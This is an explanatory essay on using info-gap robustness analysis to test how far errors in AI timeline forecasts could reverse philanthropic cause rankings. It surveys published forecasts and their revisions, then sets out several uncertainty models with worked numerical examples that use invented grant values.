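# Info-gap robustness of cause rankings to errors in AI timeline forecasts

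## How a timeline forecast enters a ranking of causes, and what info-gap analysis asks

Info-gap analysis measures how wrong an estimate can be before a decision based on it stops giving an acceptable result. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed it for machines and structures, and researchers have since applied it to other fields, including conservation and finance. It is also useful in philanthropy and public policy, where people who divide money among large problems often rely on a forecast of when artificial intelligence will transform the world, and nobody knows how accurate that forecast is.

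### Causes and arrival dates

A cause allocation divides a budget of money or working time among broad problems. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, the first in a series of reports, treats the main choice as one between global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects. Risk from AI falls under existential risk. A ranking orders the causes by how much good the next dollar would do in each, and an allocation turns such judgements into shares of the budget.

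Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives some rough markers for the threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims diverged from ours, has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Other forecasters draw the line elsewhere, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change of definition alone can move the expected date by decades. Ord chose his threshold to be useful for planning, since most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much, and events are likely to disrupt plans that mature later.

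Most careful forecasters give an arrival distribution rather than a single year. This is a set of probabilities covering every possible date, as well as no arrival in the period considered. For example, a forecaster might put 15% on arrival by the end of 2030, 45% on 2031 to 2040, 25% on 2041 to 2060, and 15% on a later date or never.

The date matters because causes pay off at different speeds. A technique for controlling advanced AI systems has to be ready when the systems are, and is worth far less if it arrives two years later. Founding a research field or building up an organisation looks poor over three years but may look excellent over twenty. Ord's own example is Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. Global health includes both fast and slow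 work. A mosquito net protects a child from the first night, while a new medical school does good over its graduates' careers.

### Ranking by expected value

The usual way to bring the forecast into the ranking is through expected value. The analyst works out how much good an option would do in each possible future, multiplies each figure by the probability of that future, and adds up the results. With *p(t)* for the probability that transformative AI arrives in year *t*, and *v(a, t)* for the value of option *a* if it does, the expected value is

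EV(*a*) = Σ *p(t)* × *v(a, t)*,

where "never" counts as one of the values of *t*.

Ord applies a simple version to writing a book. He reckons that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worthless when AI comes first and keeps its full value otherwise, it retains 80% of the value he would have given it without thinking about AI at all. That is a modest discount. A writer who put the chance at 1 in 2 would have to halve the value, and might sensibly do something else. (Ord adds a separate consideration on the other side: work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of doing it early.)

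Comparing causes works the same way, and here the forecast can change their order. For example, one grant might fund AI-risk work, and another of equal size might fund building institutions that need decades to mature. The values below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Value if AI arrives by end of 2040 | Value if later or never | Expected value at a 60% chance of arrival by 2040 | Expected value at a 40% chance |
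|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk grant | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Institution-building grant | 1 | 12 | 5.4 | 7.6 |

The AI-risk grant wins comfortably at 60%, the probability given by the forecaster above, but loses at 40%. The two grants tie at 8/17, or about 47%, so an error of 13 percentage points is enough to reverse the ranking even if every judgement about the grants themselves is right. As Rethink Priorities puts it, expected values are "highly sensitive to changes in our credences" (degrees of belief).

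### Spread inside a forecast, and error in it

An expected-value calculation accounts for the spread of a timeline forecast, which is the range of dates over which the forecaster has divided the probability, but it uses the probabilities themselves as if they were correct. Error means that those probabilities are wrong. Even a forecaster who avoids overconfidence by spreading probability from next year to never can make such an error, for example by writing 60% where a better understanding of the evidence would have supported 40%.

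A wide distribution can still be wrong in ways that change the ranking. Two forecasters can both allow for anything between 2028 and the next century but disagree about how much probability falls before 2040, and so rank the two grants in opposite orders. Ord recommends broad distributions, with good reason, since well-informed people disagree so much. His advice guards against planning for a single year, but it doesn't settle which broad distribution to use.

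The date when transformative AI arrives won't be enough to show which forecaster was right, either. If it arrives in 2070, a forecaster who gave 15% to dates after 2060 has not made a mistake, just as a weather forecaster has not made one when it rains on a day with a 15% chance of rain. Weather forecasters can show that they are reliable over thousands of days. The arrival of transformative AI is a single event that has not happened yet, so Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody can directly measure a forecaster's accuracy on it. A good record on short, well-specified questions about AI may not carry over to this one.

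A Bayesian, who expresses every doubt as a probability, would reply that doubts about the forecast can be built into it. Suppose a funder trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of arrival by 2040 at 80%, the other at 40%. The average is 60%, which gives the AI-risk grant a score of 7.6 against 5.4. The arithmetic is correct, but the average doesn't show that one of the two forecasts, used alone, would reverse the order. It also depends on the equal weights, which the funder had to estimate too. Someone with good grounds for the weights can stop there. Info-gap analysis is for people who don't think they have such grounds and want to know how wrong the forecast could be before their decision changed, without first assigning a probability to each error.

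### Ben-Haim's question

Ben-Haim came to info-gap theory from engineering. Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* traces four stages, from the assay of material, through mechanical systems and their reliability, to a general theory of decision. The question that matters here comes from the third stage, reliability. Engineers had traditionally tried to calculate the probability that a structure or machine would do its job. This required probability distributions for things such as uneven loads and the properties of new materials, and checking such a distribution can be arduous, according to Technion's *Mechanical Reliability*. In a 1996 book, Ben-Haim instead asked how wrong the models and data could be while the design still met its specification. He generalised the approach to decisions of any kind in 2001, and Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* lists later applications in fields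 including project management, medicine and homeland security.

An information gap, or info-gap, is the disparity between what a person knows and what they would need to know to decide reliably. Ben-Haim classes it as Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which means uncertainty to which nobody has assigned probabilities. The concept still applies to arrival forecasts, which consist of probabilities, because the unknown can itself be a probability distribution. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* explicitly includes this case. The forecaster keeps the distribution but assigns no probability to the size of its error.

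An info-gap analysis needs an estimate, a family of sets that widen around the estimate, and a requirement. For cause rankings, the estimate is the nominal forecast, the arrival distribution that the analyst considers the best available. When the horizon of uncertainty, *h*, is zero, the set contains only the nominal forecast. As *h* grows, the set keeps what it had and adds alternative distributions further from the forecast. The analyst doesn't claim to know the true size of *h*. The requirement is the performance target, the lowest expected value that the decision-maker will accept. Ben-Haim's list differs slightly because he counts the estimate and the sets together as the model of uncertainty and adds a system model, which predicts the result of each decision. In the example of the two grants, the system model is the pair of columns showing what each grant is worth under early and late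 arrival.

Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, works through a problem similar to an arrival forecast. An engineer believes that the force on a spring is equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum, but suspects that larger forces sometimes occur and does not know how often. The spring's probability of failure must not exceed a set limit. Suppose that limit is 1%, and the spring fails at any force above 99.5% of the supposed maximum. On the engineer's estimate, the chance of failure is 0.5%, so the spring passes. Ben-Haim's formula gives the greatest probability of forces above the supposed maximum at which the spring would still pass, which is only about 0.5% with these numbers. A forecaster has the same problem if their distribution stops at 2060 and they are unsure how much probability belongs after that year.

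We cannot tell from the formula whether half a percent is a lot or a little. Ben-Haim is clear that this takes a further judgement about how wrong the original distribution could be.

The simplest version for AI timelines uses a single date. Suppose a foundation wants to have twenty safety specialists employed when transformative AI arrives. Its best estimate for arrival is 2035, and it has enough money to pay them from the start of 2027 to the end of 2041. The plan succeeds if transformative AI arrives as late as 2041, but by 2042 the money has run out. The plan therefore tolerates a delay of up to six years, which is its robustness to late arrival. This figure doesn't measure how likely a six-year delay is.

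The six-year tolerance depends on how many specialists the foundation requires. The same money would pay fifteen specialists until the end of 2046, so if fifteen were enough, the plan could tolerate a delay of eleven years. The tolerance also depends on which forecast errors the analyst considers. If the specialists won't finish training until the start of 2032, the plan can tolerate AI arriving at most three years early, so an analyst who allows for errors in both directions has to report a tolerance of three years instead of six.

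Ben-Haim recommends robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that meets a good-enough requirement over the widest range of errors. His lecture *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load* (2025) describes the art of planning as using "the wrong model and data to make the right decision". For a cause allocation, the wrong model is a whole probability distribution, which can be wrong in more ways than a single date can. All its probability may belong a few years later, or some may belong on "never". Errors that appear equally large can harm the same portfolio by very different amounts.

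### Existing work on the question

No one appears to have published an info-gap analysis of how cause rankings respond to errors in AI timeline forecasts. The portfolio figures in the following sections are therefore invented to show how the method works, and are not estimates of what any real grant achieves.

Several writers have done related analyses. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, calculated how much of a charitable fund to give away each year when money will stop mattering at an unknown date. He tried two distributions for that date, both with a median of seven years but one with a much fatter tail of late dates. Under both, he found it best to give around 20% at first and less each year after that. This is a limited test of forecast error because it varies the shape of the distribution but not the median. It also addresses only when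 to give, after the cause has been chosen.

Two online essays discuss how to choose a cause but do not measure how much error in an arrival date the choice can tolerate. *Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity* argues for splitting donations equally among charities or causes when the donor's model may be far from the truth. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* recommends hedging across a portfolio of causes when a donor cannot justify one set of starting probabilities over the others.

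The closest policy analysis is by Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who had language models draft most of the text under their direction. They separate policies that make sense only on particular timelines, such as a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers, from investments worth making whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise inside government. They assess policies scenario by scenario, and a policy passes if it does well in both 2030 and 2050. This method doesn't show how far the probabilities attached to those dates would have to change before a mixed budget fell short of its target.

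## The starting forecast and how wrong such forecasts have been

A nominal forecast has to give a probability for each arrival date and for no arrival. Published forecasts rarely take exactly this form. They may instead give dates for a milestone in software engineering, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, or leave out the futures in which AI falls short this century.

### Candidates for the nominal forecast

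Toby Ord's forecast needs the least conversion. In his essay for Forethought, he puts his median at 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. That means a 10% chance by about 2029 and a 10% chance of after about 2126 or never. His milestone combines two of his markers for transformative AI, the ability to take over from humanity and a doubled rate of progress. He repeated the figures in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July. One of his reasons for the long tail is that, although AI keeps mastering benchmarks, nobody knows how many more abilities it still needs.

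The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). The institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

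Those dates leave out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century, so an analyst can't put them straight into an expected-value sum. Multiplying each probability by 80% corrects for this:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

Another 20% of the probability falls between 2065 and 2100, and the last 20% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The panel's headline median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the median is in the late 2050s.

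These results are rough, because each input is a median of many people's answers, and the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 80%, 20% and 50%. The product of the medians is 40%, but multiplying each expert's two answers gives 48%, 16% and 47.5%, which have a median of 47.5%.

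The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expects faster progress. In August 2026 it published dates for several milestones, assuming progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The earliest is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster there, gave this a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

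By November the group was forecasting much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who takes 50% from that range, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent arrival by then, should put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 0.70 × 0.50 = 35%. This correction matters because Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause.

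Their main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised its researchers. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year.

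| Forecast | What arrives | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, for Forethought | AI able to take over and doubling the rate of progress | None | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by about 2126 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | None, after conversion | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 |
| Halstead, for the AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
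| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

Ord's milestone is the closest to the definition of transformative AI that a planner needs. The invented forecast of 60% by the end of 2040 has about the same median as Ord's, so it is a reasonable nominal forecast for a worked example. Someone persuaded by METR's evidence would start with more probability before 2030, while someone who trusts the expert panel would start with far less before 2040.

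### Disagreement that comes from definitions

The choice of forecast can reverse a ranking. The hypothetical AI-risk and institution-building grants tie when the chance of AI arriving by 2040 is about 47%. The panel's converted figures give about 22% by that year, at which institution-building wins by 9.6 to 5.3. Ord's essay for Forethought also includes a distribution that Kokotajlo published before the latest revisions. It gives a 76% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive by January 2037. The chance by 2040 would be at least as high, and at 76% the AI-risk grant wins by 8.6 to 3.6.

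The gap between 22% and 76% exists partly because the forecasters answered different questions. The panel's AGI must be commercially available, affordable and good enough to convince most of the panel, while Kokotajlo's milestone has none of these requirements. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average the experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, a total of 35% for something like a civilisational change. This is well above the 22% for AGI, though some of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median. The institution-building grant still wins at 35%, but by a smaller margin, 8.2 to 6.1.

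Ord told Wiblin that people often use the same words to forecast very different things, and that they forecast what AI could do when the question is what it will do. The AI Futures Project found the second confusion in its own work. Before August 2026, its supporting documents implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Differences between its older and newer dates may therefore reflect both changes in the forecasters' views and a change in what they were forecasting.

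The published distribution from a survey also depends partly on the analyst's choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how an analyst turns answers from a large survey of AI researchers into a single distribution. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst then has to use judgement both in fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

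Forecasters still disagree. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave very different medians for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, although their distributions overlapped a good deal. Even forecasters who share a model can disagree. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project guessed that, apart from the model's parameters, the biggest source of disagreement with Kokotajlo about when the Automated Coder would arrive was intuition. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents would lead there sooner.

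### How far forecasts have moved

Surveys of experts go back more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported median estimates of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 50% date was 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues. Timelines had shortened by about 30% since the same survey in 2022. The questions were nearly identical in both years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the organisers recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two and got about four times as many participants. Some of the shift may therefore reflect who answered.

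The average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved much further. Over five years, the predicted time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. Five years of that drop came from time passing, so the predicted date moved about 40 years earlier.

Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks named people who have published at least two precise forecasts. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, as did Metaculus. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the list who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

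The press gave the 2025 delay a good deal of attention. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described the forecast for autonomous coding as slipping from 2027 to the early 2030s. That overstates the change, because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had written the scenario in *AI 2027* around their single most likely year, and their medians were already somewhat later. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can come well before the median.

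Kokotajlo then moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the more demanding milestone, AI good enough to replace the best human researchers, would arrive before 2029. Three months later he and his colleagues expected it in 2027.

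### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI yet, but many of the same people have made predictions about nearer events.

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains dated, quantitative predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the pace of actual events as a percentage of the scenario's pace. They got about 65% in February 2026, but the result depends on how the predictions are combined. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%.

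An error in pace matters more for distant dates than for near ones. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. That difference is small for most funders. At the same 75%, an event that a forecaster expects in 12 years would take 16.

The expert panel has made the opposite mistake and expected too little. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest horizon at 80% success would be by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for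 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had already passed the public's forecast and come close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern across 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

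The largest error was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them.

These results don't show that forecasts of transformative AI are too late by a similar amount. Forecasts that resolve early are a biased sample, because they can only be wrong by being too late. If people expect an event in 2054 and it happens in 2026, we learn in 2026 that the forecast was too late, but we can't learn that a 2054 forecast was too early until 2054. Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. A model can solve a famous problem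 long before it changes how most people live, so forecasts that define transformative AI by its worldwide effects have to allow for that delay.

### What revisions and disagreement can show

A good forecast can still be revised when new evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2040, and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to raise that to 80% or lower it to 40%. The average is still 60%, so a move of 20 points either way is consistent with good forecasting. Predictable moves are more suspicious because, as FutureSearch points out, good Bayesians who can tell which way they will update should update now. A long run of revisions in one direction, like Metaculus's, suggests that forecasters were reacting too slowly, although a series of real surprises could also cause it.

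The November revision is stronger evidence of error because the forecasters had already assigned a probability to the result that surprised them. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Their August model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either something unlikely happened, or METR's estimate is too high, or the model was wrong. The forecasters think the model was wrong but have not settled on why.

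An analyst also cannot count on errors shrinking as evidence comes in. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project expected another year of data to reduce the uncertainty on average, but thought it could grow if progress looked slow, because the probability would then spread over more years.

Disagreement among experts can show the least amount by which some of their forecasts must be wrong. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it about 30%. These estimates are about 51 points apart, so if the experts had much the same evidence, at least one group was more than 25 points away from what the evidence supported. An error of 13 points is enough to reverse the ranking of the two invented grants.

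The spread between forecasts doesn't show the maximum error, because forecasters who agree can all be wrong together. In August the AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged that three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder gave similar dates. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three, and by November they had changed their forecasts substantially.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues from this disagreement that anyone with a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the matter more clearly. Among equals, he argues, that happens half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Most of them have broad distributions. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave about a 10% chance to dates after 2050 in the distribution that Ord discusses. Ord suggests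 that it would be reasonable for a reader to combine the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil into one.

The argument is weaker when forecasters aren't equally informed, and METR's staff have seen evidence at Anthropic that others haven't. Ord gives less than a 10% chance of arrival before 2028, while Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% for a similar milestone, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If they are right, Ord's probability for the two years before 2028 is at least 25 percentage points too low, even though his 80% interval covers almost a century.

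## Sets of possible arrival distributions around the forecast

A forecast of transformative AI may, for example, put every date a few years too early, give too low a chance of "never", or rest on a method so flawed that the truth could be almost anything. An uncertainty model is the rule that determines which of these possible errors an analyst considers at each horizon *h*, and therefore which ones count as small.

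### Contraction and nesting

Ben-Haim puts two conditions on the rule. With *p₀* for the nominal forecast and *U(h)* for the set of distributions at horizon *h*, they are:

Contraction: *U*(0) = {*p₀*}

Nesting: if *h* < *h′*, then *U*(*h*) ⊆ *U*(*h′*)

Contraction means that the set contains only the nominal forecast when *h* is zero. Nesting means that every distribution in a smaller set is also in all the larger ones. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (2001), Ben-Haim treated nesting as the basic axiom and contraction as an extra one that many applications share. By 2004, in *Uncertainty, Probability and Information-gaps*, he required both.

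The robustness horizon depends on the sets being nested, meaning that each larger set contains all the smaller ones. As nested sets grow, an allocation's worst result can only stay the same or get worse, so there is a single point beyond which the allocation can miss its target. If each set instead contained only distributions exactly *h* years later than the forecast, an allocation might miss its target at three years and meet it at five, so meeting it at five would not show that the allocation could withstand a delay of three.

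Ben-Haim (2017), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*, describes two levels of ignorance. At a given *h*, nobody knows which member of the set is the true distribution, and nobody knows how large *h* has to be for the set to contain it. The analyst puts no probabilities on either. Each member of the set is itself a probability distribution over arrival dates, so a member might give a 50% chance of arrival by 2040, but the analyst assigns no probability to that member being right. If the analyst did assign probabilities to the members, they could average them into one new forecast and go back to ranking causes by expected value.

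Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Uncertainties* (2020) describes an exception, in which *h* has a physical meaning, such as the energy of a shock to a machine, and engineers know how often shocks of each size occur. No one has a comparable record for forecasts of transformative AI.

### Ben-Haim's models of an uncertain distribution

The same lecture notes contain two models in which the uncertain quantity is a probability distribution. One concerns a service whose clients gather overnight. The manager has an estimated probability for each possible number of clients, and each estimate may be wrong by up to a fraction *h* of itself. For arrival dates, the rule becomes

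|*p(t)* − *p₀(t)*| ≤ *h* × *p₀(t)* for every *t*, with the probabilities still adding up to 1.

The invented forecast from the first section gives 15% to arrival by the end of 2030, 45% to 2031–2040, 25% to 2041–2060, and 15% to later or never. At *h* = 0.2, the 45% can be anything from 36% to 54%, the 25% anything from 20% to 30%, and each 15% anything from 12% to 18%. The four probabilities must still add up to 100%, which limits the combinations. The last two can rise by at most 8 percentage points in total, so the chance of arrival by 2040 can't fall below 52%.

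The other model is for someone who trusts the middle of a distribution but not its tails. Ben-Haim starts with a normal distribution for which the evidence is good up to a certain number of standard deviations. Beyond that point the probabilities may be wrong by a fraction *h*, while those within it keep their proportions to one another. A forecaster might similarly trust the relative probabilities of dates before 2040 but not the probability of later dates. At *h* = 0.2, the 40% after 2040 could rise to 48%. The probabilities for the earlier periods would then fall to 13% and 39%, still in the ratio of one to three.

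Fractional errors work poorly for outcomes that the forecaster thought very unlikely. If a forecast gives no probability to years after 2060, no value of *h* will add any, because a fraction of zero is zero. Small probabilities also can change only by small amounts. The AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one its forecasters inferred in November, and a fractional error of 0.2 would have raised that to less than 5%.

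### Moving probability to any date

A natural alternative is to limit the total amount of misplaced probability and let it go anywhere. The measure for this is total variation distance, and the rule is

½ Σ |*p(t)* − *p₀(t)*| ≤ *h*.

Here *h*, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the probability that may be on the wrong dates. The sum is halved because it counts any misplaced probability twice, once at the date that has too little and once at the date that has too much.

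*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys methods for finding decisions that do best under the worst distribution in a set. It defines total variation distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Within a distance of *h* = 0.2, the 60% chance of arrival by 2040 could be anything from 40% to 80%. The error of 13 percentage points that reverses the order of the two invented grants is a total variation distance of 0.13.

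This model limits how much probability the forecaster may have misplaced, but not how far. Shifting 10 percentage points from 2030 to 2031 counts as the same error as shifting them from 2030 to "never". That suits someone who has no idea which dates are wrong, but it also lets drastic errors into the set at small values of *h*. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted version, which never puts probability where the nominal distribution has none. For a forecast that stops at 2060, the restricted version would again leave out all later years.

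### Mixing the forecast with anything else

The contamination model has a similar formula but a different idea of error:

*p(t)* = (1 − *h*) × *p₀(t)* + *h* × *q(t)*, where *q* can be any distribution at all.

Again *h* is a share of probability. The forecast keeps a weight of 1 − *h*, and any distribution may take the remaining *h*. The statistician Peter Huber introduced the model in 1964 for data in which some fraction of the observations come from an unknown source. A single future event has no such dataset, but *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reading that fits a forecast better, in which *h* is the probability that the source of information is unreliable. An analyst might think that the forecaster's method is probably sound but that, if it isn't, it provides no information about the date. Even on this reading, the analyst doesn't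 have to know the value of *h*.

Every date keeps at least a fraction 1 − *h* of its original probability. At *h* = 0.2, the period 2031–2040 therefore keeps at least 36 of its 45 percentage points. Under total variation, it could fall to 25.

The lowest expected value is also easy to calculate, because the worst *q* puts everything on the date when the allocation does least good:

lowest EV = (1 − *h*) × nominal EV + *h* × lowest value at any date.

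The AI-risk grant has a nominal expected value of 7.6 and is worth 4 if AI arrives late or never. At *h* = 0.2, its lowest expected value under contamination is 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.88. Under total variation it is 6.4, because the 20 percentage points of probability moved to late or no arrival can all come from dates when the grant is worth 10. Chen and colleagues describe contamination as adding probability to the worst outcomes, and total variation as also letting the analyst delete it selectively from the best ones. A total variation set therefore contains the contamination set of the same size.

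Both models need a limit on how bad an outcome can be. If some date had an infinitely bad value, any *h* above zero would allow a little probability on that date, which would make the lowest expected value infinitely bad too.

### Shifting the dates

Some errors are about time, and it then makes sense to measure them in years. Wasserstein distance does this. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with two piles of sand: the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. With *F(t)* for the probability of arrival by the end of year *t*, and *F₀(t)* for the same probability in the nominal forecast, the rule is

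Σ |*F(t)* − *F₀(t)*| ≤ *h*, adding over all years.

The dates in the forecast may be wrong by up to *h* years on average. Moving all the probability by three years is an average error of three years, and so is moving a tenth of it by thirty years.

This model gives a simple guarantee. Suppose that an allocation's value changes by at most *L* for each year that the arrival date moves. If the dates move by *h* years on average, the expected value can fall by at most *L* × *h*. The allocation still meets its target as long as that loss is no greater than its margin, meaning its nominal expected value minus the target. So

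robustness horizon ≥ margin / *L*.

With a margin of 1.8 and an *L* of 0.3 per year, the allocation can tolerate an average error of at least 1.8 / 0.3 = 6 years. Kuhn and colleagues derive the general bound for losses, and *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) gives a short proof for rewards. Six years is a minimum because *L* is the rate of change in the steepest year. An allocation whose value falls by 0.3 a year for a decade and then levels off may tolerate much more, since probability already beyond the decade can move later without further loss.

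The bound is less useful when value drops suddenly. The AI-risk grant is worth 10 if AI arrives by the end of 2040 and 4 if it arrives in 2041, so its *L* is 6 per year. The same margin of 1.8 then guarantees a robustness of only 0.3 years. A real grant probably loses value more gradually, and an analyst using this model has to estimate the rate.

"Never" is infinitely far from every date, so moving even 1% of the probability from 2040 to "never" would make the average shift infinite, and no set with a finite *h* would include the result. Taken literally, the model would therefore hold the forecaster's probability of "never" fixed, however large an error in the dates it allowed.

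To measure a shift to "never" in years, the analyst can choose a cap, a final year that stands for every later date as well as "never". With a cap of 2100, moving 10 percentage points of probability from 2040 to "never" is a 60-year shift for a tenth of the distribution, or 6 years on average. With a cap of 2140, the same change averages 10 years. A later cap therefore makes an allocation that does badly under "never" look more robust, even though the allocation is the same. Anyone who reports a robustness horizon in years should also state the cap and check whether another reasonable cap changes the conclusion.

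Wasserstein distance suits forecasts that are roughly right about what will happen but wrong about when. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. But an error in pace delays distant events by more years than near ones. The definition allows other measures of distance, so an analyst could use the ratio between waiting times instead of the difference in years. A wait of 4 years instead of 3 would then count as the same error as 16 instead of 12, and *L* would become the change in value for a given ratio.

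### Errors in one direction

Sometimes the analyst has a reason to think that a forecast can only be wrong in one direction. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of AI able to automate all white-collar work assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the rest of their reasoning is right, a slowdown can make the true date later than their forecast but not earlier. A delay-only model adds this restriction to total variation:

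½ Σ |*p(t)* − *p₀(t)*| ≤ *h*, and *F(t)* ≤ *F₀(t)* for every *t*.

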